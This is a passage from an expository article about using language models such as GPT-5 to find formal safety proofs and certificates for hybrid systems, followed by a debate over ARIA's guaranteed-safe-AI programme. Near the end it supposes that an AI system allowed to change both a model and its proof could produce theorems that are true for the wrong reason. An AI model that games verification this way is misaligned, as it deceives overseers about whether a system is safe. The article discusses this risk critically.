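| Predators and prey | a forest department can keep both populations above a minimum by releasing animals | 176 and 57 | 12.0 and 3.6 | 93 and 28 |
| Train | a train with rolling resistance and slow air brakes can stay short of the end of its track | 87 and 63 | 7.0 and 5.2 | 44 and 31 |
| Chemical reaction | a reactor never gets too hot, however anyone switches the reaction on and off | 31 and 49 | 2.0 and 3.7 | 17 and 32 |
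| Coolant | a nuclear plant's cooling system absorbs enough heat by a deadline without using too much coolant | 89 and 64 | 6.9 and 5.8 | 47 and 40 |
| Oscillators | two coupled van der Pol oscillators can start so that the sum of their positions never exceeds a limit | 44 and 59 | 3.3 and 5.5 | 27 and 41 |

The program proved all five theorems, whereas KeYmaera X's own automation proves none of them. Of the ten sets of runs, only the first set for predators and prey ended without a proof.

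The summaries made a large difference. When GPT-5 received a list of all its earlier scripts and their results instead of the summaries, the program solved only the chemical reaction and the oscillators. Kabra and colleagues added the summaries because the full record of failed attempts was long and contained little useful information. The initial analysis had only a small effect.

The coolant problem suggests how much work this could save. The coolant absorbs heat at a rate that depends on the temperature difference, which may rise or fall depending on where it starts. If the difference rises, its current value gives a lower bound on the heat the coolant will still absorb. If it falls, the level it approaches gives the bound. The proof must cover both cases and allow for the coolant that flows before the controller's next decision. Kabra and colleagues mention that a human expert needed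 three days for this proof. The program took less than an hour and cost about six or seven dollars. The three-day figure is anecdotal and comes from one person, but the difference is so large that the exact figure hardly matters.

### Keeping predators and prey in balance

The predator-prey problem shows what kind of idea GPT-5 can find. Let x be the number of prey and y the number of predators. They follow the Lotka–Volterra equations:

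```
x' = ax − bxy        y' = dxy − gy
```

Angel plays the forest department and may release any number of prey and predators in each round. Demon then decides how long the populations develop on their own and whether to play another round. The department wins if neither population is below its minimum, x_min or y_min, when the game ends. Since Demon can end the game at any moment, the department has to keep both populations at or above these minimums throughout.

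Left alone, the two populations rise and fall in an endless cycle. For example, suppose a = 2, b = 0.1, d = 0.01 and g = 1, and there are 60 prey and 15 predators. At the lowest points of the cycle, only about 51 prey or 12.6 predators are left. One can calculate these numbers from a quantity that stays constant throughout the cycle:

```
dx − g·ln x + by − a·ln y
```

But the logarithms make this quantity unsuitable for quantifier elimination, and the proof would have to work for all values of the parameters.

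GPT-5's proof uses the balance point, where both rates of change are zero, so it requires no facts about the cycles. This point is x = g/d and y = a/b, or 100 prey and 20 predators in the example. If the department releases 40 prey and 5 predators, the populations stop changing, however long Demon waits. Because the department can add animals but not remove them, the theorem assumes that neither population starts above its balance point. It also assumes that the balance point satisfies both minimums.

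Apart from some facts about the parameters, the loop invariant in GPT-5's script is:

```
x_min ≤ x ≤ g/d   ∧   y_min ≤ y ≤ a/b
```

The script then supplies the numbers of animals to release, g/d − x and a/b − y. The invariant implies that neither number is negative. A differential cut adds the claim that the populations stay at x = g/d and y = a/b, and the two minimums follow by weakening.

The script must still prove the cut. The usual rule for differential invariants fails here because the derivative of dx − g is dx(a − by), which is zero only if by = a, and the proof cannot assume this. The script uses the radical invariant rule instead. This rule applies because dx − g and its first derivative are zero at the start, and the second derivative is a sum of multiples of the two.

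The script has 49 lines, some of them unnecessary. It proves twice that the populations stay in balance, once for each minimum. It also repeatedly introduces the fact that 1 = 1, to get around a bug in KeYmaera X that blocks weakening for some goals. Z3 does the arithmetic, so the theorem depends on Z3 being correct.

The theorem has limits as advice to a forest department. The model allows fractions of animals and assumes that the department counts them exactly. If the count is slightly wrong, the populations circle the balance point instead of resting on it, and the proof does not cover how far they stray.

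### From a proof to a control envelope

The theorem states that the department can succeed, but an engineer usually wants a control envelope, which describes the permitted choices. The CESAR algorithm from an earlier section computes envelopes for systems like the train. For games in general, Kabra and colleagues use *subvalue maps*. A subvalue map assigns a formula to each part of the game, and Angel may make only choices that lead to a state in which the next formula is true. For example, after the department has chosen x_add, the number of prey to release, the formula includes:

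```
d(x + x_add) = g  ∧  x_add ≥ 0
```

This leaves only one possible number, but a subvalue map can also permit a range of choices.

The program builds the map by working backwards from the end of the game. It calculates the formulas for simple statements itself and uses GPT-5 to guess the formulas for loops, motions and choices. Z3 or KeYmaera X then checks each guess. If a check fails, GPT-5 diagnoses the failure. If the formula is correct but hard to prove, the program starts the proof loop described above. If the formula is wrong, or an earlier guess has made the current step impossible, the program goes back and replaces the bad guess.

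These tasks are harder because Kabra and colleagues removed most of the starting conditions, so the program also had to work out when the strategy succeeds. They allowed four runs and a total of $10 per problem. The program solved four of the five problems. The chemical reaction and oscillator problems each took less than seven minutes and cost less than 70 cents, while the predator-prey problem cost $2.80 and the train problem $5.50. The program must have failed on the coolant problem, because that was the only one that used up its $10.

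An earlier tool for subvalue maps solved none of the five problems, although Kabra and colleagues think it could with special rules for each. When they removed the proof loop and GPT-5's choice of where to backtrack, their own program solved two.

In a further test without the initial analysis and planning, the program produced correct maps for three problems, but one described a different solution from the one the researchers had asked for. A prover can confirm that a strategy never loses, but not that it is the strategy the user intended.

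### How much GPT-5 had to invent

In four of the five verification problems, the starting conditions already contain most of a loop invariant. For the train, they include the condition that braking now would stop it in time. For predators and prey, they imply the whole invariant that GPT-5 used. For the coolant system, the starting conditions fill several lines, and Kabra and colleagues label the main formula an invariant.

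In the chemical reaction, each unit of reactant A used up raises the temperature by a fixed amount k, so the temperature plus k times the remaining amount of A never changes, like the sum of the concentrations in Robertson's reaction. The starting conditions require this total, or the corresponding total for the second reactant, to be at most the temperature limit. The amount of reactant cannot become negative, so the temperature never exceeds the limit.

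The oscillators come without such a hint. Kabra and colleagues describe the choice of starting values as delicate, but an easy solution is to start both oscillators at position zero with velocity zero. Neither then moves, so the sum of their positions stays at zero.

The synthesis problems left out the starting conditions, but GPT-5 received a description of the desired solution in words. For predators and prey, it was told to bring the populations to equilibrium as soon as possible. For the oscillators, it was told to keep them in antiphase, meaning they always move in opposite directions. The description for the coolant system included no comparable trick, and this was the problem the program failed to solve.

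The verification results are still impressive. GPT-5 found a winning strategy and a complete proof in a language with few public examples, and KeYmaera X's existing automation could not do this for any of the five problems. But the results are weak evidence that GPT-5 can find a complicated invariant without help.

It is also unclear how well the program would do on other problems. Kabra and colleagues designed the five case studies themselves, and they added the summaries after a simpler version had failed on three of the case studies. A better test would be the 56 nonlinear competition problems that KeYmaera X cannot solve without help.

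All the experiments used GPT-5, which newer models have replaced. The theorems remain proved, but the success rate probably understates what a current model could do. Testing one would be cheap, since the ten sets of verification runs cost 55 dollars in total.

### Few examples and many examples

TLA+ is a language for specifying distributed systems, in which many computers work together. Companies such as Amazon and Microsoft use it, but few TLA+ proofs are available for training. Zhou and Tripakis (2025), in *Towards Language Model Guided TLA+ Proof Automation*, tested six language models on 93 mathematical theorems and 26 theorems about distributed protocols. One of the models was GPT-5:

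| Method | Mathematics | Protocols |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic provers with simple heuristics, no language model | 49.5% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5 writes the whole proof | 20.7% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5 divides the theorem into simpler claims | 58.1% | 42.3% |

When GPT-5 had to write whole proofs, only 16 percent of its attempts followed the grammar of TLA+. In the last method, GPT-5 only lists simpler claims in a fixed format. Ordinary software translates the claims into TLA+, checks that together they imply the theorem, and passes each one to automatic provers. If the provers fail on a claim, GPT-5 divides it again. With this method, 87 percent of GPT-5's answers were grammatically correct.

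Much of this success came from the automatic provers, however. For the protocols, GPT-5 raised the number of proved theorems only from 10 to 11. The best language model in the test, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, raised it to 13.

Kabra and colleagues also asked GPT-5 for whole scripts in an uncommon language, with much more success. The problems are too different to compare directly, but one likely reason is the number of attempts. Zhou and Tripakis allowed four per theorem, while each set of runs in KeYmaera X took 31 to 176 requests. A prover's feedback may partly make up for missing training data if the language model gets enough chances to use it.

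Developers can train a language model to write proofs in a particular language if many proofs in that language already exist. For HybridProver, Hu and colleagues trained two small models, with about seven billion parameters each, on roughly 197,000 Isabelle proofs. The name refers to a combination of two ways of writing proofs, not to hybrid systems. The first model writes up to 128 complete proofs of a theorem. If Isabelle rejects them all, the program keeps the correct parts, and the second model and Sledgehammer try to fill the gaps. This method solved 73.8 percent of 244 problems from miniF2F, a collection of mostly competition mathematics. The best earlier result in Isabelle was 61.9 percent, and Sledgehammer alone solved 10.4 percent.

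These models are small by the standards of 2026, so their score is weak evidence about the best current systems. By late 2026, researchers were using general-purpose language models to help with formal proofs in their own work. Qian and Platzer, for example, used GPT Astra to help write their Lean checker for Taylor models. One way around the shortage of KeYmaera X proofs may therefore be to have a language model write the difficult parts in Lean, because its training data includes many more Lean examples.

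### Certificates instead of whole proofs

It is also possible to ask a language model for much less than a proof, such as a single barrier certificate. Ren and Zhao (2026), in *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate*, trained a very small language model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to write these. They had no collection of solved problems to train it on, so they generated 100,000 by working backwards from the solution. They choose a random polynomial B first and then construct equations that make B fall. With B = x² + y² − 1, for example, one possible result is:

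```
x' = −2x − 2y        y' = 2x − 2y
```

The motion spirals inwards, and the rate of change of B is −4x² − 4y², which is never positive. The starting region is then placed where B is low and the unsafe region where B is high.

A candidate for B also makes the remaining calculation easier. A conventional solver has to find the coefficients of B and the evidence that B works at the same time, which is hard. Once B is fixed, the search for evidence becomes a convex problem, for which fast methods exist.

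They tested the method on 1,000 new systems with two to five variables:

| Method | All systems | Two variables | Five variables | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.0% | 81.6% | 50.0% | 1.8 s |
| FOSSIL 2.0, which trains a neural network for each system | 58.7% | 95.2% | 24.3% | 14.3 s |
| PENBMI, a conventional numerical solver | 36.4% | 54.8% | 27.2% | 24.5 s |

The comparison favours the language model, because Ren and Zhao generated the test systems in the same way as the training data. The model still failed on 39 percent of them, although the construction is meant to guarantee each one a certificate. The check is also not a formal proof, because it relies on a numerical solver that rounds.

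Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, show that such rounding can matter. Four of the seven certificates they rechecked from another tool, which relies on numerical optimisation, failed under exact conditions. In their own system, a language model proposes a certificate and, if necessary, a controller. Software then lists the inequalities the certificate must satisfy and looks for simple counterexamples. Solvers such as Z3 get 30 seconds for each inequality they can handle. The language model tries to prove the others in Lean, using the error messages to correct its mistakes. If this fails too, it proposes a new certificate.

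One of their examples has two variables, x₁ and x₂, and an equation that contains a cosine. The language model proposed the certificate 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is positive inside the circle of radius 1, and a controller that pushes the state inwards. The proof has to show that the certificate increases everywhere on the circle, so that the state cannot leave. Its rate of change is a sum of three parts:

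```
2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²)     at least 1
(x₁²/5 − 7/5)·x₁x₂                  at least −7/10
(2/5)(1 + cos x₁)·x₂²               at least 0
```

The total is at least 3/10. The proof needs only one fact about the cosine, that it is never below −1, but the one solver that could handle this inequality ran out of time. The language model proved it in Lean on the third attempt, after correcting the name of one lemma and its use of another.

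Cao and colleagues tested LLM2Cert on 105 problems, 80 of them from the literature, and it verified 81. It verified 57 with the solvers alone and 60 with Lean alone. The 81 certificates involved 296 inequalities, of which the solvers proved 253 and Lean 43. Lean was particularly useful for systems with functions such as sine and cosine. Of the 51 problems that at least one of five older tools could handle, LLM2Cert verified 40, while the older tools together verified 19, or 11 under exact conditions.

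The form of the feedback mattered, as in the KeYmaera X experiments. Cao and colleagues tested a language model on 26 inequalities for which the first Lean proof had failed. The model repaired one proof when told only that its proof was wrong, 17 when given Lean's raw error messages, and 21 when given a sorted version of the messages that also suggested suitable lemmas.

A benchmark of 105 problems is much stronger evidence than five case studies, but its task is narrower. Each certificate covers a system with a single set of equations and a fixed controller. In a dL proof, the certificate could serve as a differential invariant for one stretch of motion, but someone would still have to prove the rest of the program, including its loops, its jumps and the choices that the model leaves open.

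## Would AI-found proofs make large world models verifiable?

The proofs and certificates that language models have found so far are about systems with few variables. A world model of a power grid or a city would have thousands of variables, or far more. Some researchers expect AI to close this gap, but finding proofs is only one of the difficulties in verifying large models.

### The hope and the money behind it

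Dalrymple and colleagues concede that formal verification is often hard even for fairly simple programs. They write that combining automated reasoning with machine learning "could make this substantially easier", and that the gains might grow as AI improves. They sketch a system in which one language model translates mathematical literature into formal statements and another tries to prove them. Provable and useful statements become training material for both models. The prover would deal only with formal mathematics and learn little about the outside world, which they consider a safety advantage.

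ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, funds this idea through a £59 million programme, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA had reserved £18 million for a team that would develop specialised AI systems. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he dropped this plan because several general-purpose models in a row had exceeded his expectations, and he thought many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive anyway. The £18 million now goes to tools for building and checking proofs, according to his successor, Ammann, in the revised programme thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*.

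This decision shows what ARIA expects of general-purpose AI, but it isn't evidence that AI can verify large physical models. The programme has also changed its first target to cybersecurity, and Dalrymple suggests a verified firewall as a demonstration. Ammann points to a project by the US defence research agency DARPA in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a helicopter with people on board. She adds that proof effort has "historically scaled poorly with system size", and hopes AI will change this.

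### A common framework instead of one logic

Ammann lists differential equations, hybrid automata and several kinds of probabilistic model among existing modelling languages. She argues that choosing any one of them would limit the programme too early. ARIA is therefore looking for a common framework in which people can define and combine such languages. The framework should allow infinitely many variables, such as the temperature at every point in a room, and handle both chance and open choices.

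dL doesn't meet these requirements by itself. A dL formula has a fixed, finite list of real variables, and probabilities need a separate extension. dL could still be one of the languages inside the framework, because hybrid programs can express every hybrid automaton. So far there is little sign of this. The thesis doesn't mention dL, and none of the 22 theory projects that ARIA lists has it in the title. Researchers in the field have at least heard of it, since Teuber (2026), in *GSAI Seminar April 2026*, presented the dL method for neural network controllers to a seminar on guaranteed safe AI.

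Ammann also doubts that every system will have a proof that someone can write down as a formula. Her example is a neural network that keeps a power grid stable. For such cases she proposes *neural certificates*, which do the same job as the barrier certificates and Lyapunov functions from earlier sections but are trained neural networks. A small trusted program then checks each certificate.

In dL, a certificate of this kind could serve as a differential invariant if dL can express it. A ReLU network is a list of linear formulas, each valid in its own region. A network with 50 units has up to 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) combinations of active and inactive units, although many never occur. KeYmaera X's arithmetic solvers could not go through such a list, so a specialised checker would have to do it, as in the work on neural controllers. The thesis also requires a checker that works on many steps in parallel,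 so that AI agents don't have to wait for it. KeYmaera X is far from this. It needed 54 million steps to certify a tenth of a time unit for two oscillators.

### What better search can do

AI helps to find invariants, although GPT-5's successes came on problems that contained large hints. But a search can succeed only if there is an invariant short enough to write down. A general polynomial of degree 4 in 4 variables has 70 coefficients. With 42 variables, as in the reachability competition's power grid, it has 163,185, and with 10,000 variables about 417 trillion. A usable invariant for a large system must therefore consist of small pieces that each contain few variables. Whether such an invariant exists depends on the system, not on how much AI searches.

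Arithmetic is a harder limit because, for some formulas, every equivalent formula without quantifiers is doubly exponentially long in the number of variables. Even a perfect algorithm for quantifier elimination would need doubly exponential time to write the answer. An AI system can only avoid such formulas, perhaps by replacing a difficult inequality with a simpler lemma, as Fulton and colleagues did for the skydiver, or by supplying a witness that is easy to check.

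Witnesses grow much more slowly with the number of variables. For an inequality of degree 4, a common kind of witness is a square table of numbers that expresses a polynomial as a sum of squares. The table has 15 rows for 4 variables and a manageable 946 for 42, but it would have about 50 million for 10,000. Some true inequalities also have no witness of this kind.

The models in published dL proofs are small by comparison. The ground robot and its obstacle have up to fourteen variables, and the largest test problem for Pegasus has sixteen. Reachability tools have handled 125,000 variables, but only for linear motion over a limited time. A city with 100,000 moving cars would need at least 200,000 variables for positions and velocities alone, and about five billion pairs of cars must not collide. Nobody will prove this as a single formula, with or without AI, so verification depends on whether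 the proof can be divided into parts.

### Reusing a proof after a change

A large model changes often, and proving everything again after each change would be impractical. Prebet and Platzer (2026), in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, use differential refinement logic to carry a proof from the old version of a system to the new one. If α ≤ β, meaning that β can reach every state that α can, then whatever holds after every run of β also holds after every run of α. Applying this is difficult because a small change inside a program is often correct only under conditions that hold at that point.

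Their main example is ACAS X, a US Federal Aviation Administration system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid other aircraft. An earlier safety proof used a formula for safe advice that refers to all future moments, which makes the proof simpler, but an aircraft's computer can't evaluate the formula quickly. A second formula avoids this problem by listing separate cases. The two formulas are equivalent only under some simple conditions, for example that certain constants are not negative, and dL's usual rule for replacing one formula with an equivalent one doesn't allow conditions. Moving the safety proof to the second formula therefore took more than 200 tactics. With the new method, one proves that the conditions hold wherever the program uses the formula, then replaces it there. This took 16 tactics.

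Checking such changes by eye is risky. Suppose someone adds these two statements to a program, where y is a new variable that nothing else uses:

```
?y = 0; y := 1
```

If y starts at 0, the test passes in the first round of a loop but fails in the second, because y is now 1. The model therefore leaves out all longer runs, including any accidents in them.

Prebet and Platzer also turn the event-triggered car from an earlier section into the time-triggered one in four changes, each taking about five to ten manual steps. Only the last change requires reasoning about motion, to prove that a car that has passed its test stays within the safe distance for a whole control cycle. An important limit for world models is that the method can't directly justify changes that give the system new behaviour, such as a new kind of road user. Someone has to isolate the new behaviour and prove it safe separately.

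### Joining proofs from different languages

Real systems also combine parts that engineers describe in different languages. *Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Ulbrich and colleagues, 2026) studies a car whose controller is a Java program. Java's integers can overflow and its objects are stored in shared memory, and neither feature fits easily into dL. Java provers, in turn, can't handle differential equations.

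They therefore prove two separate facts. In KeY, a prover for Java, they show that the controller brakes whenever the car gets too close to a stop sign. In KeYmaera X, they show that a car that obeys this rule stays behind the sign for one control cycle and can still stop afterwards. Two formulas connect these facts. One sets the acceleration in the physical model to a hundredth of the whole number that the Java program chose. The other multiplies the real distance and speed by 100 and rounds them to the whole numbers that the program reads. Rounding can be off by half a unit, so the braking rule adds 1 to the measured speed and subtracts 1 from the measured distance.

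Teuber and colleagues also prove that combining two relatively complete logics gives another relatively complete logic under certain conditions, including that the two can exchange whole numbers. Joining languages then creates no new kind of difficulty in principle. This is close to what ARIA wants from its framework, but the work is still at an early stage. Isabelle has checked the proof rules, but the combined proof for the car is only a sketch, and a practical tool is future work.

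### What dividing a system saves

Both methods leave open how to divide a system with many similar parts. The usual answer is a *contract* for each part, which specifies what the part assumes about its neighbours and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. If an engineer replaces a part with one that fulfils the same contract, the rest of the proof remains valid.

Ten cars driving in a line show how much this can save. Each car has a position, a velocity and an acceleration, so the whole line has 30 variables if we ignore parameters such as the braking power. One could prove in a single step that no car hits the one ahead. Alternatively, one could prove it for each car separately, using the position and velocity of the car ahead and a guarantee that this car never brakes harder than some rate B. Each of these proofs has five variables. The table compares the work for three ways in which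 the number of steps might grow with the number of variables m:

| Steps for m variables | Ten proofs with 5 variables | One proof with 30 variables |
|---|---|---|
| m³ | 1,250 | 27,000 |
| 10^m | 1 million | 10³⁰ |
| 2^(2^m) | 43 billion | a number with 323 million digits |

The last row is only the worst case for quantifier elimination, but it shows why contracts have to be short. Reducing the number of variables from five to three would cut each proof from 4.3 billion steps to 256.

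The estimate assumes that each part can be proved safe from a guarantee about its neighbours that mentions only a few variables, however many parts there are. The line of cars satisfies this assumption because the proof for each car needs a guarantee only about the car ahead. The first car has no car ahead, so the argument can go from front to back without becoming circular. If the cars are all of one type, a single proof with symbolic parameters covers every car, and the amount of arithmetic doesn't grow with the number of cars. But an ordinary dL formula can't express the conclusion for all line lengths at once, so the last step needs a proof assistant such as PVS.

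Power grids satisfy the assumption less well, because all the generators in a connected grid share one frequency. Suppose each of 1,000 power stations guarantees that its output is within 1 megawatt of the plan. A proof from these contracts has to allow for a total error of 1,000 megawatts. If the errors are random and independent, the total is typically only about 32 megawatts. The contracts make the proof possible, but an operator who relies on it has to keep far more power in reserve than the grid is likely to need.

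Someone also has to find the contracts. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that some AI components have no formal specification to put in a contract, and they cite methods that infer contracts automatically. Language models might be good at this, since a contract resembles an invariant, but none of the experiments in the previous section tested it.

### Probabilities that nobody knows

Using the smaller figure for the grid would require a proof about probabilities. Ammann wants specifications that limit the probability of harm relative to what would happen if the AI system did nothing. The stochastic versions of dL can express some of these limits, and AI could search for the functions that their proof rules need. The result would depend on the probabilities in the model.

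Independence is often the weakest assumption. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of two redundant components, which rarely fail together if their failures are independent. If each of two sensors fails once in 1,000 trips, both fail on the same trip only once in a million. But if fog blinds both of them once in 10,000 trips, the true rate is at least a hundred times higher, and a prover can't discover that shared cause. Using a range of probabilities instead of a single number makes the model more cautious, but the range has to come from data.

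### The case against formal world models

Critics of guaranteed safe AI focus on this gap between model and world. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that in the physical world we can at best hope for guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. His example is the Mars rover Perseverance, whose engineers used formal verification to rule out certain failures caused by bugs in the landing software. This didn't cover the landing itself or a broken transistor. One analysis that Dickson cites attributes only about 20 percent of the failure risk of Mars missions to software.

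He considers most of the serious threats from AI much harder to model than a landing. He argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, simulating a single very simple cell for 20 minutes was about the limit of what researchers could do. Even a perfect simulator would need detailed measurements of the body to start from.

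Dickson accepts that AI will probably get better at proving theorems, but expects it to help much less with building models and collecting data, where human experts have already spent millions of hours. The experiments with language models show progress on proofs and certificates, but they don't test his prediction about modelling, because in all of them the language model was given the equations.

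The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes a similar objection. The speaker, who maintains the widely used software-testing tool Hypothesis, supports formal verification as one method among several. He says that requiring a world model only moves the problem, because developers then have to show that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time listing specific threats and examining each one.

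A proof also has to describe the machine actually being used. Dickson asks how a buyer could know that the device on the table, with all its circuits, is the one the proof describes. For an AI system on the internet, the user can't inspect anything. Ammann raises the same question as a research problem for ARIA and mentions cryptographic methods that might help.

### How supporters reply

The first reply is that a world model doesn't have to be complete. In a response that appears with Dickson's essay, a reader objects that he attacks a stronger proposal than the one Dalrymple and colleagues made. They suggest a DNA synthesiser that provably can't produce certain pathogens. For known pathogens, this requires checking sequences against a forbidden list, not simulating a human body. But this reply makes the goal achievable by narrowing it, since such a machine could still produce a dangerous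 sequence that isn't on the list.

People are the part of the world that is hardest to predict, which is why Dalrymple and colleagues would model them with nondeterminism. In dL, a pedestrian who walks along a road at velocity u could be:

```
u := *; ?(−V ≤ u ∧ u ≤ V)
```

A proof requires no assumptions about what pedestrians want or notice, so it covers distracted and malicious ones alike, as long as nobody moves faster than V. But the machine must move more cautiously, like the ground robot that had to slow from 1.48 to 0.77 metres per second once its obstacles could move.

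The method works for pedestrians because physics limits what they can do in half a second. It is much less useful for a chatbot because people can do almost anything with an answer, including something harmful. A verifier that considers every reaction would have to reject nearly all answers. To avoid this, the modeller would have to exclude some reactions, and would need evidence that people don't react in those ways.

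A world model can also include the possibility that it is wrong. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a policy that is safe in the model stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose ε is one in a million and a car decides every half second. The guaranteed probability of staying safe is then 99.3 percent for an hour of driving, 84 percent for a day and practically zero for a year. The car may do much better, since an error in the model needn't cause an accident. But a guarantee for long periods requires an extremely small ε, and only measurements can justify such a value.

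Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that AI can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that sufficiently accurate world models must then be possible. This isn't convincing for formal models. An AI system could plan with knowledge implicit in a neural network and correct its mistakes along the way, but a proof needs an explicit model that is right in advance.

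Their most general reply to the complaint that models can be wrong is stronger. Every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit, so that people can examine them and a runtime monitor can check some of them. This doesn't settle whether building a model is worth the effort. It probably is for a train, because the equations are well known, but nobody knows which equations to write for the spread of misinformation.

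### Deciding what to prove

Even a correct model is of little use if the specification leaves out something important. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that words such as "harm" are vague, and that a measurable substitute can stop matching what people mean once a powerful system optimises for it. Better proof search doesn't fix this and may make it worse, because it also finds proofs of theorems that are true for the wrong reason. KeYmaera X proved a faulty car controller safe because the model excluded the runs with accidents. An AI system allowed to change both the model and the proof could produce many such theorems.

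If machines write and check the proofs, Ammann expects people's work to shift to reviewing the specifications and assumptions, because trust will then depend on them. ARIA is funding tools that point reviewers to hidden assumptions and unusual cases.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could help here too, by looking for situations in which two proposed specifications conflict. For the car at the red light, one specification might be that the car never passes the line, and another that it never passes the line while the light is red. A program could show the engineer a run in which the light turns green and the car drives on, which the first specification forbids and the second allows. The engineer can see at once which one is right. For a power grid, the question might be how much risk of a blackout to accept in exchange for cheaper electricity. People will disagree about this, and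 Ammann's thesis calls for research on how those affected could take part in the decision.
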